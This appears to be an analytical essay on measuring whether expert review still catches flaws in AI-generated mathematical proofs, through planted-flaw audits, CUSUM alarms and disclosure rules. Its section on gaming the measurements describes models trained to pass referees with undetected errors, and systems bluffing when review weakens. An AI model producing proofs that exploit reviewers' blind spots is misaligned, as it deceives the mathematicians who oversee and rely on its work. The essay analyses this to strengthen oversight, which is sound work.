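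As with refutations by formalization, the organizer can instead compare batches at the same age, which doesn't require knowing *h*. But no correction for delay can account for flaws that nobody will ever find, because these never lead to withdrawals.

### When more withdrawals are good news

More withdrawals may mean that AI systems are producing more flawed proofs or that readers are finding flaws faster, and both can give the same count. In the next table, slow readers find half the fatal flaws within 12 months, and fast readers find half within two months.

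| Situation | Found in months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Total found | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flaws, slow readers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 24 flaws, fast readers | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 72 flaws, slow readers | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 | 51 |

If withdrawals rise from 7 to 21, the literature may contain far fewer undiscovered flaws than before or three times as many. The timing of the discoveries helps to distinguish the two cases. Fast readers find most flaws early, so later discoveries are rare. If discoveries continue at almost the same pace, that suggests readers are slow and many flaws remain.

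A fall in withdrawals is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that people have stopped reading the proofs. Fakti reports that the Association for Human Mathematics responded to the October release by calling on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If some of them also stopped reading OpenAI's manuscripts, withdrawals would fall while the flaws remained.

Recording who or what found each error can reveal a drop in experts' contribution that timing can't show. Suppose 20 papers are withdrawn in each of two years, typically a month after publication. In the first year, experts found 15 of the errors by reading. In the second, they found 4, and AI checkers or formalization found the other 16. The count and the delay are the same, but experts found far fewer of the errors. As with the machine-found share, though, better machines could also cause this shift.

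It also matters whether the person who found the flaw was reading the proof or using the result. An expert who finds a flaw while checking a new paper shows that careful reading still works. If the flaw is found only because a later theorem contradicts the result, every earlier reader missed it.

The four cases look quite different once the register includes these details:

| Claim | Kind of failure | Finder | Time to correction | Had outside experts accepted a flawed proof? |
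|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems | Known results | Bloom | Very short | No |
| First Proof problem 2 | Broken argument | First Proof's organizers and other mathematicians | At most six days | Not known |
| "Ten Advances" | Missing attribution and wrong statement | Specialists in the fields | Days for the announcement | No sign of it |
| Three October manuscripts | Broken argument | Disputed | One day | No sign of it |

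None of these cases clearly shows outside experts accepting a fatally flawed AI proof, so counting them as "four failures in a year" would not help estimate how often experts miss such flaws. The quick corrections don't show that experts rarely miss them either, because three of the claims were famous enough to attract immediate scrutiny, and OpenAI may have found the October error itself. The organizer would learn more by taking a random sample of obscure manuscripts and recording when the first outside expert finished reading each one and what they concluded.

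## Combining the measurements into a warning

More withdrawals, less agreement or longer reviews can each have an innocent cause, but fewer explanations fit when several measurements change together. Suppose reviewers found 85% of planted flaws last year and spent 20 hours on each proof, but this year they find 70% and spend 12 hours. Subtler flaws could explain the extra misses, but they would normally make careful reviewers take longer, so rushed reviewing is the better explanation.

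### Patterns across the measurements

In this table, "detection" means the share of planted flaws that reviewers find.

| What happens together | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement stays high while detection falls | Shared blindness | See whether graders miss the same planted flaws |
| Reviews take longer while detection stays steady | Strain | Look for more unfinished reviews and overtime |
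| Reviews get shorter while detection falls | Superficial review | Give some reviewers a longer minimum time |
| More errors surface after acceptance while detection stays steady | Unrepresentative planted flaws | Plant flaws modelled on the late errors |
| Detection falls on new proofs but not on the anchor set | New proofs are harder to check | Test clearer rewrites of the same proofs |
| Detection and false rejections both fall | More lenient reviewers | Compare checkers at the same strictness |

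When graders miss the same flaws, the problem is easy to overlook because their high agreement seems reassuring. Suppose two graders each used to miss 10% of planted flaws and now miss 40%. If their misses were independent, their agreement on flawed proofs would fall from 82% to 52%. If it stays at 82%, the correlation between their misses must be about 0.6, and 31% of flawed proofs get past both graders, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. A journal that added a referee with the same training would catch far fewer additional flaws than it expected.

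Late errors are evidence that the planted flaws are unrealistic only if people are looking for errors as hard as before. Formalizing twice as many accepted proofs will expose more errors even if the planted flaws are realistic. The organizer should therefore compare errors per proof checked, in batches of the same age.

Watching more measurements also creates more false alarms. If six measurements each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a round, and the alarms are independent, at least one will go off in 26% of rounds and two or more in only 3%. But the alarms aren't independent, since tired reviewers could be slow, inaccurate and inconsistent at once. A sensible rule is to let only the miss rate on known flaws trigger a formal warning. A change in any other measurement would trigger an investigation and cheap precautions, such as recruiting more reviewers.

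### What to keep fixed between rounds

First Proof is the closest existing model for a regular measurement round. For the June batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians for unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and had another expert check each proof. The contributors also recorded in advance how hard each problem was, for instance by noting how long it had taken to solve. First Proof ran every AI system itself, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.

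But First Proof was designed to measure AI systems, and its rounds can't show whether referees are getting worse. First Proof (2026) reports that in October the system ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than the corresponding entry in June. The rules also changed. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers now lost points, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they were unsure. Thirty reviewers met for two days, as in June, but five systems could have given them 50 solutions instead of 39. At eight hours a day, that would leave under 10 reviewer-hours per solution, down from about 12.

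If October's referees had missed more flaws, the cause could have been longer proofs, less time, subtler errors or weaker reviewing. A round designed to measure reviewers needs these parts:

- **An anchor set.** It should contain sound and flawed proofs that nobody has published. First Proof publishes its solutions and referee reports, which is good practice for a benchmark, but later reviewers could look up the verdicts.
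- **Fresh proofs from each model generation.** Some should have planted flaws and others natural flaws that experts have already confirmed. Including some unused proofs from the previous model helps separate a change in the model from a change in the reviewers.
- **Matched difficulty.** The organizer should match the problems by field, length of the human proof and the contributor's difficulty estimate. Matching the AI proofs by how hard they are to check would remove the very change that the round is meant to detect.
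- **Fixed hours.** Every reviewer gets the same time limit and tools as in the last round.
- **Rules written in advance.** These include the detection threshold, the treatment of unfinished reviews, the reasons for excluding a proof and the response to a warning. The organizer should deposit a dated copy with somebody else.

The anchor set lets the organizer divide a decline into two parts. Suppose reviewers missed 15% of flaws in both the anchor set and the new proofs last time. This time they miss 22% in the anchor set and 30% in the new proofs. The natural scale for comparing these rises is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of misses to catches:

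log-odds = ln[*m* / (1 − *m*)].

The log-odds of a miss rise by 0.47 for the anchor set and 0.89 for the new proofs, so weaker reviewing explains roughly half the decline and harder proofs explain the rest. This split is only a rough guide because the anchor set is small. Nine misses in 40 reviews, or 22.5%, are compatible with a true miss rate of about 11% to 38%.

Annual audits may be too slow, because reviewers could face a new kind of proof long before the next one. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. It released the model's Navier–Stokes solution 11 days later, and by 21 September it said the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. Slipping a few flawed proofs into ordinary refereeing throughout the year would give a faster warning.

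### A running alarm

The organizer can update a score after every review of a flawed proof instead of waiting for a round to finish. The method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and comes from factory quality control. Suppose a miss rate of 15% is tolerable and 30% is not. A miss is twice as likely at 30% as at 15%, so each miss adds ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69 to the score. A catch is less likely at 30%, so each catch changes the score by ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19. The score starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good reviews can't hide a later decline. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 3.

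| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Catch | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss | Catch | Catch | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss |
| Score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 3.38 |

Here the alarm goes off at the eleventh review, after six misses. The fastest possible alarm takes five misses in a row.

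A higher signal level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These averages use the unrounded weights and start from a score of zero:

| Signal level | Reviews between false alarms, at a 15% miss rate | Reviews until the alarm, at a 30% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 120 | About 20 |
| 3 | About 400 | About 33 |
| 4 | About 1,200 | About 47 |

With 138 reviews of flawed proofs in a round, a signal level of 3 gives more than a one-in-four chance of a false alarm per round, and a level of 4 gives about one in ten. But going from 3 to 4 delays a true alarm by about 14 reviews. If the same reviewers judge five ordinary flawed proofs for every one in the audit, they will judge about 70 ordinary ones during that delay and miss about ten more than at the old rate. Level 3 is better for an organizer who can investigate alarms easily, but 4 is safer if an alarm would make several journals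 suspend acceptances.

The alarm works best for the change it was designed to detect. The score tends to rise only when the miss rate is above about 22%. At 20%, catches still lower the score slightly faster than misses raise it. An organizer who wants to detect a rise from 15% to 20% needs different weights and many more reviews.

Counting several reviews of the same proof, or entering results as they arrive, could trigger false alarms. If five reviewers all miss the flaw in one proof, their misses add 3.45 to the score, so one unusually hard flaw sets off the alarm by itself. The running score should therefore include only one review of each flawed proof, chosen in advance. Reviewers who find a flaw often finish early, while those who miss it may use all their hours, so the misses in each batch tend to arrive together at the end. Entering results in the order in which the organizer assigned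 the proofs avoids this clustering, but it requires waiting for slow reviewers.

### Extending a trend

Suppose reviewers miss 12%, 18% and 27% of flaws in proofs by three successive model generations. With a detection threshold of 10%, review has already failed, but a journal still needs to know how quickly it is getting worse. A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so it is better to draw the line through the log-odds:

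| Generation | Miss rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | −1.99 |
| 2 | 18% | −1.52 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.99 |
| 4 (forecast) | 38% | −0.50 |
| 5 (forecast) | 50% | 0.00 |

The log-odds that reviewers miss a fatal flaw rise by about 0.5 per generation. If this continues, reviewers would miss half of all fatal flaws two generations after the last measurement. A straight line through the percentages would reach 50% about one generation later than that.

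Three points are too few for much confidence in either forecast. If each miss rate comes from 138 independent reviews, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of 28% to 72% for the fifth generation's miss rate. The miss rate could take anywhere from one to seven generations to reach 50%. The three points lie almost exactly on a line, but this is mostly luck. Even if the true log-odds rose at a constant rate, sampling error would leave the measured points this close to a line only about one time in fifteen.

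The range also assumes that the trend continues, but reviewers might get better tools, a company might train a model to explain its proofs more clearly, or a new generation of models might bring a sudden jump. Generations also don't last a fixed amount of time, and it can be hard to assign one to a system like ProofCouncil's October entry, which combined five models from three companies.

### A question that forecasters could answer

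A forecasting question needs a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. One example is: "In the first qualifying audit published by 31 December 2027, will expert reviewers miss at least 30% of planted fatal flaws in AI proofs?" These criteria would settle it:

- The proofs are research-level, and the AI system that wrote them first became publicly available in 2027.
- Each reviewer has published in the proof's field and has up to 25 hours, with no AI checker.
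- The audit has at least 60 completed reviews of flawed proofs, each of a different proof, and at least 60 of sound ones. A second expert has confirmed that every planted flaw is fatal.
- Reviewers reject at most 10% of the sound proofs, and at most 20% of all reviews end without a verdict.
- The organizer deposited the rules before the first review and has no funding from the company whose system wrote the proofs.
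- The answer is the measured miss rate among completed reviews, not an estimate of the true rate. If nobody publishes a qualifying audit, the question is void.

The last rule matters because nobody appears to have published such an audit yet. If "no audit" counted as "no", a low forecast might mean only that people didn't expect anyone to pay for one. Forecasters also have to allow for chance. If the true miss rate were 25%, more than one in five audits with 60 reviews of flawed proofs would measure 30% or higher.

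Forecasters could get a faster answer by asking about First Proof's next batch, due in the first half of January 2027: "By 30 June 2027, will First Proof publicly confirm a fatal flaw in a solution that its referees passed in January?" This is a weaker measure, though, because a "no" could mean that nobody had rechecked the solutions.

### How people could game the measurements

Once a measurement affects publicity or publication, people have a reason to influence it. A company could train a model on referee reports until its proofs pass more often. The training would reward correct proofs, but also proofs with errors that referees don't notice. An audit that used only planted flaws might miss this change, because people write those flaws, not the model. The best protection is to include natural flaws from the newest model in the audit.

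First Proof's penalty for wrong answers gives systems less reason to bluff, but only if referees catch the bluffs. Suppose a solution that passes earns one point, a rejected one loses one point and submitting nothing scores zero. A system that never expects referees to miss a flaw should submit only if its proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. If referees pass every sound proof but miss a share *m* of the flawed ones, the system gains on average by submitting whenever its chance of being correct is above

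(1 − 2*m*) / (2 − 2*m*).

This falls to 29% when referees miss 30% of flaws, and to zero when they miss half. Weaker reviewing could therefore attract more flawed submissions, which would further raise the share of accepted submissions that contain errors.

Reviewers could lower their miss rate by rejecting almost everything, so the organizer must also publish the false rejection rate. The organizer could also skew the result, planting obscure flaws to make it dramatic or obvious ones to make it reassuring. This is harder to do if one group prepares the flaws, another runs the reviews, and someone outside both holds the answer key until the verdicts are in. The organizer should also commit to publishing every round, including those with embarrassing results.

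### Independence from the laboratories

AI companies have the proofs, the computing power and much of the money that an organizer needs. Taking their help can be fine, but letting them decide what the organizer publishes would be a problem. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also made its problem contributors promise not to work for AI companies during the project, according to Abouzaid and colleagues.

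OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an advisory board, and in September 2026 they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine unpaid members (AGMAI, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). According to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), they signed nothing limiting their public statements apart from confidentiality requirements. The group can therefore criticize OpenAI, but it has no power over any company's decisions.

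In AI safety, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, the same kind of access as employees and kept no veto over what they publish (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*). Outsiders with similar access to a company's mathematical work could see how many flawed proofs its internal reviewers reject, a number no public record contains.

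Money for independent audits may already exist. OpenAI is giving $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that will help mathematicians examine AI results, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat*. Money and resources from Anthropic and the foundation itself bring the total to $15 million. The full audit described earlier takes 6,900 expert hours, or about $1 million at $150 an hour. The foundation will award the funding, but the announced uses are workshops, conferences and special programmes, so somebody would have to propose an audit.

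### What laboratories should disclose

AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and the rest is advice for companies that continue to do so.

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual process of a preprint, journal review and talks. It has a longer list for results that nobody yet understands. Many of the items would also help an organizer measure reviewers:

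| What AGMAI recommends | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Assigns each proof to a model generation |
| Explain how the company chose the problems, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Helps estimate the share of flawed submissions |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible, state what remains unformalized, and link the written and formal versions | Helps to find silent repairs |
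| Use repositories that no AI company controls and that record every change | Preserves evidence of corrections and withdrawals |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Separates known results from broken proofs |
| Rewrite the proofs in the style of ordinary papers | Saves reviewers time spent on bad writing |

A model that rewrites its own proof may make a flawed step read more smoothly without fixing it. AGMAI encourages companies to release the original output along with the rewritten version. An organizer could use both to test whether reviewers find fewer flaws in the rewritten one.

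AGMAI also asks companies to pay for people to understand the results, while existing nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money. The Simons initiative broadly fits that request.

OpenAI's October release, a week later, only partly followed the recommendations. According to IBTimes Australia, it included estimates of computing power and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. OpenAI put the release in its own GitHub repository. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in a statement (AHM, 2026) that OpenAI had ignored the group's central premise by testing problems on an internal model at all. Hindustan Times reports that at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that companies were not keeping their promises of transparency.

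Woit argues in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that mathematicians should adopt the standards of experimental science and require a detailed explanation of how AI agents obtained a result. A commenter replied that nobody asks human mathematicians to make inspiration reproducible, and that a computer-verified proof is already easier to reproduce than most research. That is a fair answer for someone who needs only a verified theorem. It doesn't work for the many proofs that haven't been formalized, because how far to trust an accepted proof depends partly on how many flawed ones the reviewers had to catch.

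AGMAI's list of disclosures doesn't include how many of the failed attempts looked like finished proofs, or how many flawed proofs the company's own reviewers passed before somebody caught the error. An organizer would want both numbers. Companies could also share unreleased sound proofs with organizers, who could plant flaws in them.

### What a signal should trigger

When the alarm goes off, the organizer should first check the data for scoring mistakes, repeated proofs and changes in the reviewers' time or tools. The journals involved should know about the alarm during this check, which should take days, not months.

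If the alarm still stands after that check, journals need to know which accepted proofs are now doubtful. The last time the score was zero is a good estimate of when the decline began. In the example with 11 reviews, the score was last zero after the first review. Journals should arrange repeat review or formalization for proofs of the same kind that they accepted after that date, starting with those that other papers rely on.

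The response for new proofs should depend on the pattern in the other measurements. If reviews are superficial, reviewers should get more hours and fewer proofs each. If the graders share a blind spot, a second referee should come from a different background or use different tools. If even unhurried specialists miss the flaws, journals should require formalization for that kind of proof, with a specialist checking the formal statement. In fields where formalization isn't yet possible, journals can publish the result as unverified.

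Withholding the proofs themselves is more controversial. The Yang–Mills committee found its check before release worthwhile because the first formal theorem was too weak. Douglas and colleagues argue for holding such material for a short, fixed period, which they compare to the few days that arXiv moderators take with a new submission. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit replies that a month of secrecy left nobody able to challenge OpenAI's misleading claims. His objection is strongest when the company has already announced the result, as OpenAI had. A journal that receives a warning can instead delay acceptance and leave the proof public, so that outside readers can keep looking for flaws.

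The people who run the warning system shouldn't decide alone how to respond to a warning. Douglas and colleagues wrote similarly of their own committee that the group that applies a policy of delay should not set it. They want an open discussion under a professional society. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) gives such societies a reason to start one, because it asks professional bodies and funders to develop policies on AI in publication and review. The societies could agree on the responses before the first round, when nobody yet knows whose proofs or reviewers will do badly.

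They also need a rule for ending the restrictions. The organizer can run the alarm in reverse, adding 0.19 for each catch and subtracting 0.69 for each miss, again not letting the total fall below zero. Reaching 3 takes at least 16 catches, so a few good reviews can't restore confidence. The proofs in this test should come from the newest model, because by then reviewers might have learned to catch the old model's mistakes.
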